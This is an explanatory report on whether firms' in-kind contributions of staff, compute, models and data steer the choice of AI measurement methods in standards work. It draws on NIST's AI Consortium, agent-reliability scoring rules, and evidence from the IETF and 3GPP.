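# Do in-kind contributions from firms shape which measurement methods become standards?

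## How a measurement method becomes a standard, and what steering would mean

An in-kind contribution is something other than money that an organisation gives to a joint project, such as staff time, equipment, computing power ("compute"), data, software or the use of a building. Public agencies that develop ways of measuring artificial intelligence depend on these contributions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce, works on AI measurement with outside organisations through the NIST AI Consortium. Members take part under a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a contract that lets a federal laboratory receive funds from outside parties but not pay them.

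AI companies have much of what this work needs, including the models, the machines that run them and many of the people who know how to test them. They also sell the products that the tests will score, so their contributions might steer the choice of method. A contribution steers that choice if the standards body adopts a different method than it would have without the contribution. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether this happens in an AI consortium, so most of the evidence comes from older bodies that write standards for the internet, mobile phones and cybersecurity.

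ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, define a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Julia Lane, professor emerita at New York University, starts from this definition in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (2026), a report for NIST. Under this definition, a popular AI benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) is not a standard until a recognised body approves a document that contains it, however many companies quote their scores on it.

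Specialists in measurement also separate a method from a procedure. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the field's vocabulary, defines a measurement method as a "generic description of a logical organization of operations used in a measurement" and a procedure as the detailed description, including any calculation that produces the result. This matters for steering because a committee can agree on a general method, such as giving the system some tasks and counting the successes, while the details that decide the ranking are in the procedure, which fewer people examine. AI evaluators rarely distinguish the two terms. For the question of steering, "measurement method" therefore covers what the test measures, under which conditions and by which steps, and how it turns the results into a score.

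### From proposal to adoption

Standards bodies have their own rules, but most follow a similar process. *Standards at a glance*, from the British information service AI Standards Hub, lists six stages: proposal, drafting, comment and voting, approval, publication, and later review. At each stage, somebody has to supply labour or equipment.

Before drafting starts, the body checks that there is a need for the standard, that the topic falls within its remit and that the necessary resources are in place. At ISO, the last condition means that a majority of the participating members of the relevant technical committee must approve a new project, and at least five members must actively support it and nominate experts. A good idea that attracts no experts therefore does not become a project.

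Once the body accepts the proposal, a working group of specialists writes the text. Most of them are volunteers whose employers pay their salaries. Someone writes the first draft, and the rest of the group then argues about it. The first drafter probably has an advantage, since every change needs a reason and someone to write it, but the size of that advantage is an empirical question.

The method then has to be tested. The regulations of ASTM, which publishes test methods for materials and products, require every test method to include a precision statement covering repeatability (how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats the test) and reproducibility (how closely results agree between laboratories). The figures come from an interlaboratory study, which ASTM defines as one where several laboratories each produce repeated results on one or more materials. The laboratories supply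 the staff and machine time. If too few of them will run a method, it has no precision statement and cannot meet the requirement.

Stakeholders then vote on the draft and attach comments, and a draft that fails goes back to the working group. Some bodies, including ISO, open their drafts to public comment. After publication, use of a US standard is voluntary unless a regulator makes it compulsory. Lane treats adoption by users as the main outcome of interest, since a standard that nobody applies has no effect. "Adoption" can therefore mean either the group's choice of a method for its document or the market's later use of that document. Steering, as defined above, concerns the group's choice.

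NIST is trying a variant of this path for AI in its Zero Drafts project. It asks for input, picks a topic, releases a concept paper or outline, turns the responses into a draft, revises the draft through further rounds of comment and submits it to a standards body as a proposal. In July 2026 it released a draft on public documentation for AI models and datasets, with comments due by 16 September. A companion text on testing, evaluation, verification and validation was then an outline. NIST plans to send that text to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC. After that, NIST expects to have no more influence over the result than a typical contributor.

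In the slides *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's AI standards and guidelines group, lists the NIST AI Consortium as one of the project's sources of input, alongside email, listening sessions and a coordination working group. A company's work in the consortium can therefore influence the wording of a proposed international standard. That influence is limited for now because the testing draft will offer a general framework and will not focus on specific methods, so companies can contribute concepts and vocabulary more easily than a particular scoring rule.

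### Why the choice of method matters

A scoring rule that looks like a technicality can determine which system ranks first. Suppose two AI systems take a test of 100 tasks. System X always solves the same 50 tasks and never solves the others. System Y solves each of 90 tasks half the time and never solves the remaining 10. If each system gets one attempt per task, X scores 50% and Y scores 45% on average.

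If each system tries every task ten times and a task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, X gains nothing from the extra attempts. Y fails a given task ten times in a row with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, so it solves nearly all of its 90 tasks. Two attempts are enough to reverse the ranking. If a task instead counts as solved only when all ten attempts succeed, Y solves almost none.

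| Scoring rule | System X | System Y (average) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50% | 45% |
| At least one success in two attempts | 50% | 67.5% |
| At least one success in ten attempts | 50% | 89.9% |
| Success on all ten attempts | 50% | 0.09% |

Evaluators write the lenient rule as pass@k and the strict one as pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. If a system solves a task with probability p, its lenient score for that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k and its strict score is p^k. Because p is unknown, as *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) explains, evaluators run each task m times, count the successes and calculate the chance that k of those attempts, drawn at random, would satisfy each rule. At k = 1 both scores equal the average success rate. The gap between them grows with k and is largest for systems whose results vary most between attempts.

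*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Y. Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 507 simulated office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts at each. Software checked the final state of the records, and a task counted as done only if every check passed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.50% of single attempts and completed 47.53% of the tasks on all 20. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.70% of single attempts and completed only 10.93% of the tasks on all 20, though it completed 89.35% at least once. The gap between the two models was about 15 points on single attempts and about 37 points when every attempt had to succeed. Coding agents showed a similar pattern in *SWE Atlas* (2026), where scores fell by a factor of two to three when all three attempts had to succeed instead of at least one.

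A committee's choice of tasks can also change which model comes first. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall average in the office test, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 65.36%. But GPT-5.4 led by 68.12% to 49.95% on the travel-booking tasks, and the Chinese model Kimi-K3 came first on the retail tasks with 82.24%.

Each of these rules suits some use. A programmer who can run automated tests and discard failures may care mostly about whether the tool eventually succeeds, whereas a bank that lets software alter customers' accounts needs it to be right every time. A company whose model is highly capable but unreliable can therefore argue for the lenient rule in good faith. Measurement science has no settled answer either. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lists among the field's open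 questions how evaluators should choose metrics for a given goal and how they can tell best-case or worst-case performance from average reliability. A contributor's preference can have more influence when the technical arguments leave several defensible options.

### Favour, volume and silence

People who worry about corporate influence usually have favoured treatment in mind, which is the plainest form of steering. A working group judges a proposal more leniently because of who submitted it, and accepts a text it would have rejected from a stranger. It may do so out of gratitude for a donated laboratory or fear that the donor will leave.

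One firm can write most of a standard without any favouritism if it submits far more proposals than the others. Suppose a large firm, L, pays enough engineers to submit 200 proposals, while a small firm, S, submits 20. The group judges every proposal on its merits and accepts 30% from each firm. L then has 60 accepted texts and S has 6, so L has written 91% of the accepted texts. L also submitted 91% of the proposals, and its share stays the same because the acceptance rates are equal.

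Favouritism is therefore hard to detect from a list of authors. If the group favours L and accepts 40% of its proposals while still accepting 30% of S's, L has 80 of the 86 accepted texts, or 93%. This substantial bias raises L's share by only two points, so an observer who looked only at the final document would hardly notice it.

Whether the volume of L's contributions amounts to steering depends on what would have happened without them. If L's engineers did routine work that others would have done in much the same way, L supplied labour without changing the method. If L's proposals repeatedly assumed its own way of testing, and nobody else had the staff to write up another, L's contributions changed the standard, even though the group treated everyone alike.

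A company could also influence a standard by declining to fund a method it dislikes, which is hard to detect because it leaves no rejected proposal behind. ISO requires five members willing to nominate experts, so an alternative can fail before any vote on its content. An alternative can also fail for lack of compute. Scoring one model for reliability as Li and colleagues did takes 20 complete runs of each of 507 tasks, or 10,140 runs, compared with 507 for a single attempt at each task. A working group without donated compute or model access may settle for the single attempt, and its minutes would show no dispute because nobody argued for anything else. A company could also decline to contribute for ordinary budgetary reasons, with the same effect on the standard.

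### Telling influence from competence

Companies tend to contribute in areas where they already have expertise. A firm that has spent years testing software agents will offer staff who know agent testing, and those staff will propose the method they use at work. If the group adopts that method, an observer can't tell from the outcome alone whether the contribution changed the decision, the method was the best one available, or the firm joined because the group already leaned towards its approach.

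Attendance figures cannot show whether firms steer the choice of standards. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) found that 20 organisations supply half the representatives in chartered groups at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the membership body that writes web standards, but cautions that influence may depend on an organisation's roles and resources.

Comparing acceptance rates is a better start because it removes the effect of volume. In the example above, L's acceptance rate is 40% and S's is 30%, a difference that barely appears in the authorship shares. The public record of proposals at 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile-network standards, allows such comparisons, but they are noisy for small contributors. With only 20 proposals, S's acceptance rate has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so a real ten-point advantage for L could easily be mistaken for chance.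 Analysts would need to pool data from many small firms or many years.

Equal acceptance rates do not prove equal treatment either, because L might send in weaker proposals and have them accepted just as often. L might also send in better proposals, in which case a higher rate would be fair. Telling these cases apart requires a measure of quality that does not depend on the group's own verdict.

Timothy Simcoe and David Waguespack got around part of the problem in *What's in a (Missing) Name?* (2009), a study of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's core protocols. The IETF announced each new proposal by email. Between 2000 and 2003, when submissions piled up before meetings, staff often replaced the authors' names with "et al." The omissions were unrelated to the authors' ability, so Simcoe and Waguespack could compare announcements with and without names.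 They classed authors who had chaired a working group as high status.

Hiding a chair's name reduced a proposal's chance of publication more than hiding an ordinary author's name did. In the published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, names explain up to three-quarters of the difference in publication rates between high-status and low-status authors. The reason seems to have been attention. The IETF received about 80 new or revised manuscripts a week, averaging 23 pages, and proposals that visibly came from chairs drew more discussion and went through more revisions. Names made no difference for proposals that a working group had in effect commissioned, which were sure of readers anyway.

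Simcoe and Waguespack then tested whether the preference was unearned, using a method from the economics of discrimination. If a group accepts favoured people's work on easier terms, that accepted work should be worse on average. But documents by chairs received more citations within the IETF than documents by other authors, and about as many from patents and academic journals. The researchers tentatively concluded that a well-known name carried real information about quality. Because they studied personal standing, their results provide little direct evidence about employers or donated resources. The results do show that identity can change what a standards body publishes, and that this effect can be large without being a sign of bad judgement.

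A natural experiment on gifts would need a similar accident, such as a merger or a round of layoffs that leads a company to abruptly pull its engineers out of several working groups. If the company's preferred methods then did worse in those groups than in groups where its staffing had not changed, and the methods themselves were no worse than before, the staff time had contributed to their earlier success.

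Researchers can also compare drafts with final texts. They would collect the written comments on a document's first public version, mark every change in the final version and trace each change back to whoever asked for it. NIST's Zero Drafts suit this approach unusually well because the drafts are public and submissions become part of the public record. Researchers could not learn from the comparison what a contributor persuaded the drafters to write before the first release, or which objections the drafters anticipated and avoided. If a company and three universities asked for the same change, researchers could not tell whose request mattered. They would also miss any option that nobody wrote down.

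### Lane's proposal for evaluating standards

The fullest official attempt to ground standards in evidence is the report that Lane wrote for NIST. An earlier version, *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (2025), is dated November 2024, and NIST published the final text as a contractor report in January 2026. Lane found very little earlier work on whether standards achieve their goals, and most of it is descriptive. Lane thinks this is partly because people often treat the finished standard as the goal.

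Lane borrows the tools that economists use to evaluate public programmes. The evaluator first writes down a theory of change, a chain that runs from inputs (such as experts' time, existing research and metrics, and the standards body's infrastructure) through activities and outputs to outcomes and final goals such as faster innovation and justified trust. The evaluator then estimates the counterfactual, or what would have happened otherwise, which could be the status quo, no standard or an alternative standard.

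A before-and-after comparison is not enough, because other things change in the meantime. Lane subtracts the change in a comparison group, and the same could be done for gifts. Suppose a donor's preferred method won in 40% of working groups before the donor began to provide compute and in 60% afterwards. If the method's success also rose from 40% to 50% in similar groups that received no compute, at most ten of the twenty percentage points can be attributed to the gift. This calculation, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that the two sets of groups would have followed the same trend without the gift. That assumption may not hold because of self-selection, which Lane also warns about: firms and sectors that take part in writing standards may differ systematically from those that do not.

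As it stands, the proposal would not detect steering. Lane treats the standard as the intervention and asks what effects it has. The inputs enter the chain as resources that a committee has gathered, with no record of which company supplied them or what it wanted. An evaluator could follow the plan, find that a standard sped up innovation and increased trust, and still not know whether a rival method would have won with different backers.

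The framework could still be used to study steering if it were applied to an earlier stage, with the contribution as the intervention and the group's choice of method as the outcome. Lane's remark that the right counterfactual may be an alternative standard suits this version, since steering is defined by comparison with the method that would otherwise have been chosen. The evaluation would require records that standards bodies now have little reason to keep: which methods were considered at the start, who paid for the work on each, and which were dropped for lack of support. Lane advises evaluators to begin collecting data before the intervention, and this is nearly essential for studying steering because nobody can reliably reconstruct an abandoned method from the published standard. Lane adds that best practice is for independent outsiders to carry out the evaluation.

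The main obstacle may be the small number of cases. Lane quotes NIST's observation that relatively few projects in the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI have focused on measurement, and warns that an evaluation can fail because there are too few cases or too many confounding factors. With only a handful of AI measurement standards, a statistical comparison of groups with and without a given donor would have almost no power. For settings that are hard to evaluate, Lane suggests combining case studies and process analysis with a few selected causal tests. For AI consortia, that probably means following individual methods from the first offer of help to the final text.

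## What firms bring to the NIST AI Consortium, and who decides

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and three days later NIST announced a consortium to help carry it out. NIST counted on in-kind contributions from the start. In the founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), it wrote that it wanted to use members' "additional resources and capabilities" to meet the order's requirements.

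NIST received over 600 letters of interest in the initial 75-day submission period. According to NIST's page *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*, which uses the group's old name, it had admitted more than 200 organisations by 8 February 2024, and membership later passed 280. The members include state and local governments, non-profits, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. The members first met in person in December 2024, at the University of Maryland.

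The public then heard little until 29 May 2026, when NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and reopened it to new members. NIST (2026) cites President Trump's January 2025 order on American leadership in AI and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. In 2023, the consortium's aim was a measurement science for "safe and trustworthy" AI. It now works on AI measurement, innovation and adoption, and its stated goals include promoting the use of AI technology developed in the United States. These goals give the agency a reason to prefer methods that vendors find easy to accept, regardless of what the vendors contribute.

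### Six task groups and a new vocabulary

In its July 2026 *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST said it had organised the work into six task groups and expected activity to resume "in earnest" that August.

| Task group | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation zero draft | A draft standard to submit to private standards bodies |
| Annotation for AI risks and validity | A toolkit for NIST's programme on assessing the risks and impacts of AI |
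| AI evaluation and measurement methods | A prioritised account of gaps and open questions in evaluation science |
| Bias effects and notable generative AI limitations | Research with IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack |
| AI documentation cards | Templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests |
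| Chemical and biological security | Exchange of ideas on measurement relevant to these risks |

The zero-draft group has the most direct route to a formal standard, but the annotation group may have more influence over actual scores. Annotators label a system's outputs, for instance as harmful or harmless, and their instructions act as a scoring rule whenever a test relies on those labels. The group on measurement methods comes earlier in the process because it decides which open questions deserve attention. A firm that persuaded this group to prioritise its preferred problem would affect later standards without proposing a method.

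The government has also changed the agenda, and more visibly than any donor. In 2023 NIST asked members for expertise in 17 areas. Its joining page, updated in October 2026, lists 11. NIST added security vulnerabilities and dropped seven areas: AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), human-AI teaming, socio-technical methods and fairness. Specialists in the dropped subjects can still apply, and one task group still has bias in its name, but NIST no longer asks for their expertise. If the consortium recruits fewer fairness researchers, it will probably receive fewer proposals for measuring fairness. The published record doesn't show whether companies lobbied for the change. NIST attributes it to the President's orders and the Action Plan, and tells applicants that activities may change with government priorities.

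The October page also invites firms to help build "a measurement science for super intelligence". That wording follows Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence*). Federal agencies must now write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The term normally means an intellect beyond human ability, but according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI, and it exempts existing rules, contracts and grants.

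For now, the order changes the consortium's vocabulary but not the systems it measures. It also gave Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress, and a narrower or wider definition could eventually change what falls within NIST's work. The consortium has kept "AI" in its name, and Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some federal agencies were still using the old term in early December.

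### What a member has to give

Every member signs a CRADA or, if the law bars it from doing so, a separate agreement. NIST also uses CRADAs for its cybersecurity projects. The consortium's template dates from December 2023 and sets out several kinds of obligations for members.

Members contribute technical expertise, models, data, products, infrastructure for projects, and space for meetings and visiting researchers. NIST has kept these categories almost unchanged since the founding notice. Some contributions bear much more directly on the choice of measurement method than others. Lending a conference room earns a firm some goodwill and perhaps a say in the timetable, but a firm that supplies data may be supplying the test questions, and its staff may write the instructions for scoring the answers.

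A company that lends models can also affect a measurement method without asking for anything. Test designers usually try out candidate tasks and drop those that all available systems pass or all fail, because such tasks can't tell systems apart. If only one company has lent models for the trial, the remaining tasks will be the ones that separate that company's models from each other.

Each member also owes $1,000 a year and an intellectual contribution, so an organisation should not be able to join just to watch. The fee is too small to buy much influence. If 280 members all paid, NIST would collect $280,000 a year. If an engineer costs an employer $250,000 a year and spends a tenth of their time on consortium work, the employer contributes $25,000 of labour, or 25 times the fee. Ten such engineers from one company would come close to matching the fees of the whole membership. Nearly everything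 of value that members give is therefore in kind, and companies differ far more in how many engineers they can spare than in whether they can afford the fee.

The CRADA's ban on payments to members protects NIST from the charge that it is subsidising favoured companies, but it also prevents NIST from using the agreement to fund a method that has no rich sponsor. Suppose a university group has a promising way to test whether software agents behave consistently, but nobody free to turn it into a written procedure. NIST cannot pay for six months of a researcher's time under the agreement. It can ask its own staff to do the work, look for separate funding, or hope that another member takes an interest. If none of these works out, the only method ready for trial will be one from a company that also supplied three engineers to work on it.

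This is the weakest point in the design, because firms could steer the outcome by submitting more proposals, even without any favouritism. How often this happens in the consortium depends on how much of the technical work NIST does itself, and NIST has published nothing that would let an outsider estimate that share.

### Who has the final say

NIST picks the members of the steering committees that oversee the consortium's work, and NIST's consortium manager makes the final decisions. A company therefore cannot get its way by bringing more voters, as it might try to do in a standards body where members decide by ballot. NIST also warns applicants that it cannot guarantee it will use the products they propose, so it can turn down a testing tool that would tie a method to one vendor.

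These protections against favours and packed committees are probably the strongest in the design, but they also concentrate the decision in a few public officials. A firm that wants a particular method needs to persuade only them, and its engineers may be the people who first explain the technical problem to them. The manager can reject a proposal, but it is harder to choose an alternative that nobody has developed. Rejecting an approach that a committee has worked on for four months also sets the agency back by that long.

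NIST's choice of committee members matters for the same reason. NIST could appoint a university or a consumer group alongside the large developers, or it could choose whichever organisations contribute most, reasonably enough, because they know the work. Under the second policy, organisations would gain authority by contributing more. NIST has not published criteria for these appointments, and its public pages do not name the committees' members.

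The agency also loses its final say once it hands the zero drafts to private standards bodies. A company that failed to persuade the consortium manager could send its engineers to a standards body's committee to argue for the same change. But the handover also gives outsiders a chance to remove something that a member put in.

Members have 30 days to review results before publication, but only to look for their own proprietary information. A company cannot use this review to hold back a report because its model scored badly or because it thinks the scoring rule is unfair. However, if a company lends a model on confidential terms and then identifies the details of its failures as proprietary, NIST might have to publish an average score without the cases that would let others judge the method. How likely this is depends on how strictly NIST interprets the word "proprietary".

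### Gifts that can leave

Members keep ownership of whatever they contribute and may leave on 30 days' notice. Companies would be unlikely to lend valuable models or data on other terms, but these terms mean that a measurement method may depend on a contribution that could become unavailable within a month.

Suppose a group builds a test of 800 tasks, of which one company owns 500. If the company leaves and takes its tasks, 300 remain. For a system that solves about half of them, the standard error of its score rises from 1.8 percentage points to 2.9, so similar systems become much harder to distinguish. The remaining tasks may also cover different skills. New scores would not be comparable with earlier ones, and other laboratories could not repeat the original measurement.

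The group might then give in to the company on a disputed point to keep it from leaving. The company would not have to make a threat, since everyone in the group would know it owned the 500 tasks. A group can reduce this risk by asking for a permanent licence at the start, mixing data from several donors, or writing the procedure so that it works with any suitable dataset. The last option suits a standard best, but it leaves more of the details to whoever runs the test.

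The exit clause can also limit influence, because it applies to every member. A small member that thinks a large one has taken over a task group can leave and, if its agreement allows, say why, though the amended CRADA makes speaking out harder.

### First come, first served

NIST says it selects participants who have sent complete letters "on a first come, first served basis". This leaves little scope for favouritism, because the rule goes by the date of the letter rather than the sender's size or connections. But it does nothing to balance the membership. A developer with a government-relations office will see a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, on the day it appears, while a small charity may hear of it weeks later.

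Suppose 600 applicants, half of them companies, compete for 280 places. A random draw would give companies about 140 places. If the places went to the first 280 letters, and companies had sent 70% of those, companies would get 196. NIST has not published the order of the real letters or their breakdown by sector, so nobody outside the agency can check whether anything like this happened in 2023. The agency did allow for some balance of skills, since it planned to start work once it had enough letters to cover all the necessary "components and capabilities". That condition concerns expertise, so a group made up entirely of vendors could meet it.

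The order in which organisations apply matters less now, because NIST accepts letters with no deadline, expects to review them about twice a year, and has announced no ceiling on membership. If places are not limited, the order affects only who waits a few months. Organisations outside the United States may apply, but individuals may not, which excludes independent experts who have no legal entity to sign the agreement.

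The government estimates that the application form takes five minutes. NIST then screens and verifies every applicant under its "internal processes and procedures". These may be sensible security checks, but they complicate the "first come, first served" rule, because an outsider cannot tell whether a rejected applicant was too late or failed the screening. For research on national security, NIST keeps sole discretion over who takes part and may add further security requirements, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the May notice. That may limit who can take part in tests of dangerous capabilities, and companies with experience of classified work would have an advantage.

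A consortium with 100 universities and 100 companies could still get most of its drafts from five firms. Balancing the work would require some attention to who writes the drafts and who runs the trials, which a rule about the order of letters of interest doesn't address.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

Existing members did not have to reapply after the renaming. The May notice said they might be asked to sign an amendment, while that day's press release said they must. By late July, NIST's Technology Partnerships Office had sent draft amendments to all original members with active agreements. The figure of 280 members therefore describes the consortium under its old name, and fewer may have signed the new terms.

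The amendment's main purpose is to bind members to the consortium's new direction. NIST appears not to have published the full text or a list of the altered clauses. Its FAQ does not cover the fee, the steering committees, the 30-day review or the notice period, so it is unclear whether those parts of the 2023 template changed.

NIST is more open about its publicity rules. Under the amended agreement, a member may describe its role only with a fixed statement that it is collaborating with NIST on measurement science and that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any. Members may share NIST's own announcements. A member that wants to publish an opinion article on the subject must send the draft to NIST for its public affairs office to review and clear. NIST says it will take "appropriate action" against anyone who goes beyond these limits.

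The restriction removes one reward for contributing, because a company that lends its testing software cannot advertise the loan as a seal of approval. But it also burdens people who might report a problem. If a small member believed that a task group had adopted a large donor's scoring rule to keep the donor happy, it would have to submit any article saying so to NIST, the agency that made the decision. NIST might well clear the article, but some members would probably not try.

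Members must also name, in their agreement, every person who takes part, including temporary helpers and staff who assist with the research but never deal with NIST. A new participant cannot start until NIST returns a signed amendment adding their name. This burdens small organisations that have no contracts office, and it slows down any firm that wants to quickly add many engineers to a task group. It also gives NIST an unusually complete record of who has contributed labour. With those names and the successive drafts, a researcher could test whether a method did better in groups where its sponsor had more people.

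### What outsiders can see

There appears to be no public list of what each member has contributed. The nearest thing is NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives*, a page of statements from current and provisional members. The statements express support (Adobe, for example, was "honored to join") but don't show which members supplied models, which supplied data and which supplied neither.

In 2023 NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that, by the time of the renaming, the agency had not published any records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. The October 2026 joining page still describes a hub where interested parties can work together, but that sentence no longer includes the words "open and transparent". NIST now says it will give members the complete list of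 activities, with their goals and outcomes.

Secrecy about contributions prevents outsiders from comparing the methods donors favoured with those the task groups chose, which would reveal any steering. Members can make the comparison, but many have an interest in the result and all need clearance to publish their views. The secrecy is not itself evidence of steering, since companies have ordinary reasons for not wanting rivals to know which datasets they own.

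The letters of interest may be a useful source, because each applicant has to state its intended role, its expertise, and the products, services or data it would use in the consortium's activities. NIST tells applicants to leave out proprietary information and says it will not treat anything in the letters as proprietary. A request for them under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records, should therefore meet fewer objections based on trade secrets than requests for most company documents. The letters would show what more than 600 applicants offered in the first round. A researcher would still need the members-only list of activities and the early drafts to learn which offers NIST took up and what happened to the methods that came with them.

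## Paid staff time and the proposals put to 3GPP

NIST publishes little about what each member of its AI consortium contributes, whereas the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) puts most of its records online. Anyone can look up who attended a working-group meeting, which company sent them, what they proposed and what the group decided. These records make 3GPP one of the best places to study whether paid staff time influences a standard.

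Standards bodies from Europe, Asia and North America set up 3GPP in 1998 to write common specifications for 3G mobile networks, and it later wrote those for 4G and 5G. A company joins through one of these bodies, often for a small fee, and then pays its engineers to draft texts and travel to meetings.

### How a proposal gets into a specification

A new feature starts as a "work item", which needs the backing of at least four members who promise to help write it. Large committees called technical specification groups each cover a broad area, such as the radio link or the core network. They approve work items and pass them to working groups, which meet six to eight times a year on different continents.

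Before a meeting, engineers submit written proposals, called contributions, and the chair decides which ones the group will discuss. Authors present their proposals, and anyone in the room may object. The author then has to negotiate with any objectors and bring back a revised text, sometimes several times. If the group still can't agree, the chair can call a vote, and the proposal needs at least 71% support. Once a specification is about 80% complete and the parent committee has approved it, members can alter it only through a change request, which sets out the exact edit.

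Staff time gives a company formal rights as well as a chance to write proposals. A company gets a vote by sending someone to two meetings and keeps it as long as it doesn't miss three in a row. An engineer who attends can also delay a rival's proposal by objecting, perhaps for good technical reasons. Some corporate groups hold several votes because each member has one and subsidiaries can join separately. Leiponen (2005), in *Clubs and Standards*, counted 338 members in August 2000 but only 250 after removing regional subsidiaries.

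### The hours and the paperwork

*Unpacking 3GPP standards* (Baron, Gupta and Roberts, 2015), a draft that assembles thousands of 3GPP meeting records, gives the fullest count of this labour. Baron worked at Northwestern University, and Gupta and Roberts worked for Qualcomm, which develops mobile technology and earns royalties on its patents. Baron and Gupta (2018) published a revised version under the same title and disclosed that Qualcomm had funded research at Baron's centre. The figures here come from the 2015 draft.

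Delegates spent 3,452,040 hours in working-group meetings between 2005 and 2014, assuming that everyone on the attendance list was there for eight hours on every day of the meeting. The actual figure could be higher or lower, because delegates may leave early or work late. At 220 working days a year, this is about 1,960 years of full-time work. At the $250,000 a year assumed earlier for an engineer, companies contributed about $490 million of labour, not counting travel, preparation or the research behind the proposals.

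Two working groups deal most directly with measurement. RAN4 writes radio performance requirements, which set how well phones and base stations must work, and RAN5 writes the conformance tests that show whether a device follows the standard. Together they took about 16% of the hours. Test methods are also revised often. Two of the ten specifications with the most change requests up to 2012 are conformance specifications for phones, with 2,264 and 2,070 requests.

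A minority of firms submit most of the contributions. In RAN5, 157 firms attended meetings but only 74 submitted a contribution, and the ten most active firms submitted 73% of the total. In RAN4, 125 of 211 firms contributed, and the top ten submitted 72%. Across all the working groups, nine firms submitted 60% of contributions, while 161 of the 492 firms that attended submitted nothing. Firms that submitted nothing may still have objected to other firms' contributions, which these figures would not show.

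The record of decisions covers 301,316 contributions from 2005 to 2013.

| What the working group did | Contributions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 81,527 | 27% |
| Asked for a revision | 73,601 | 24% |
| Noted without deciding | 63,045 | 21% |
| Did not discuss | 44,610 | 15% |
| Rejected, or the author withdrew it | 21,260 | 7% |
| No decision recorded | 17,273 | 6% |

Baron and colleagues conclude that fewer than a third of proposals enter the standard, but the table doesn't quite support that. Suppose an engineer submits a text, revises it twice and gets the third version approved. If each version is recorded as a separate document, the approval rate is 33%, although the proposal succeeded. The total also includes letters between committees and other documents not meant for a specification. Of the contributions that ended in approval, rejection or withdrawal, 79% were approved.

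Of 152,854 change requests that reached the parent committees between 1994 and 2012, the committees agreed to 52% and rejected 2%. Most of the others went back for revision or were withdrawn by their authors. Working groups had already dealt with many objections before requests reached the committees, so a researcher looking for signs that firms steered the standards would learn more from the revisions than from the final decisions.

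Groups never discussed 44,610 contributions, usually for lack of time. Even if chairs treat everyone alike, small contributors are more likely to have nothing discussed. If each proposal has a 15% chance of being skipped, a firm that brings one proposal has a 15% chance of having nothing discussed, while a firm that brings ten has almost no chance of this, provided the omissions are independent.

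Baron and colleagues suggest that acceptance rates for different kinds of firm could help show whether the process is fair, but they do not report any. Their totals show who attended and who wrote proposals, but cannot distinguish a firm that submitted many proposals from one that was favoured.

### Alliances outside the meetings

In a 2005 paper, Leiponen compared the success rates of 122 member firms to test whether those that belonged to more outside industry groups in 2000 had more influence inside 3GPP in 2001 and 2002. These memberships also take a lot of staff time. Motorola belonged to at least 35 wireless organisations in 2002, including 3GPP, and Leiponen estimated that taking part in just one could cost millions of dollars a year in fees, travel and staff.

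Firms that belonged to more outside groups held more chairs and had more success with change requests, after adjusting for size, patents and industry. Each additional membership was associated with about 25% more chair or vice-chair positions. Leiponen attributes this to companies using the smaller groups to settle differences, polish proposals and line up support before submitting the proposals to 3GPP.

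Only about a third of the firms made any change requests, and those that made none were recorded as having a success rate of zero. A link between memberships and success could therefore exist partly because well-connected firms were more likely to submit requests. Firms may also have differed in skill in ways the data did not capture, and Leiponen warns that the results cannot establish cause and effect.

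Leiponen found that company size had little consistent effect on the success rate of change requests but a highly significant effect on the number approved. Large firms seem to have won more changes mainly because they asked for more. Ericsson submitted 364 requests under its own name in the two years, while only 42 firms submitted any, alone or with others. Wealth was not enough to secure influence, since large computer and electronics companies that had come late to mobile technology did worse than other firms on most measures of it.

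*Competing Through Cooperation* (Leiponen 2008) followed firms over time and used two natural experiments that changed their connections, a merger of industry consortia and the arrival of Asian firms. Consortium membership increased firms' contributions to new specifications, and contacts made in consortia helped firms with change requests. This is the strongest evidence from 3GPP that resources spent on cooperation affect the text of a standard, though it concerns contacts, not the number of engineers a firm sends.

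An earlier version of the 2008 article, Leiponen (2006), also titled *Competing through cooperation*, reported that firms central in 3GPP's committees could gain further influence through change requests. The 2008 abstract attributes influence to contacts from consortia instead, so the claim about committee position is less secure. If it holds, firms whose engineers help to write a specification are also better placed to amend it later.

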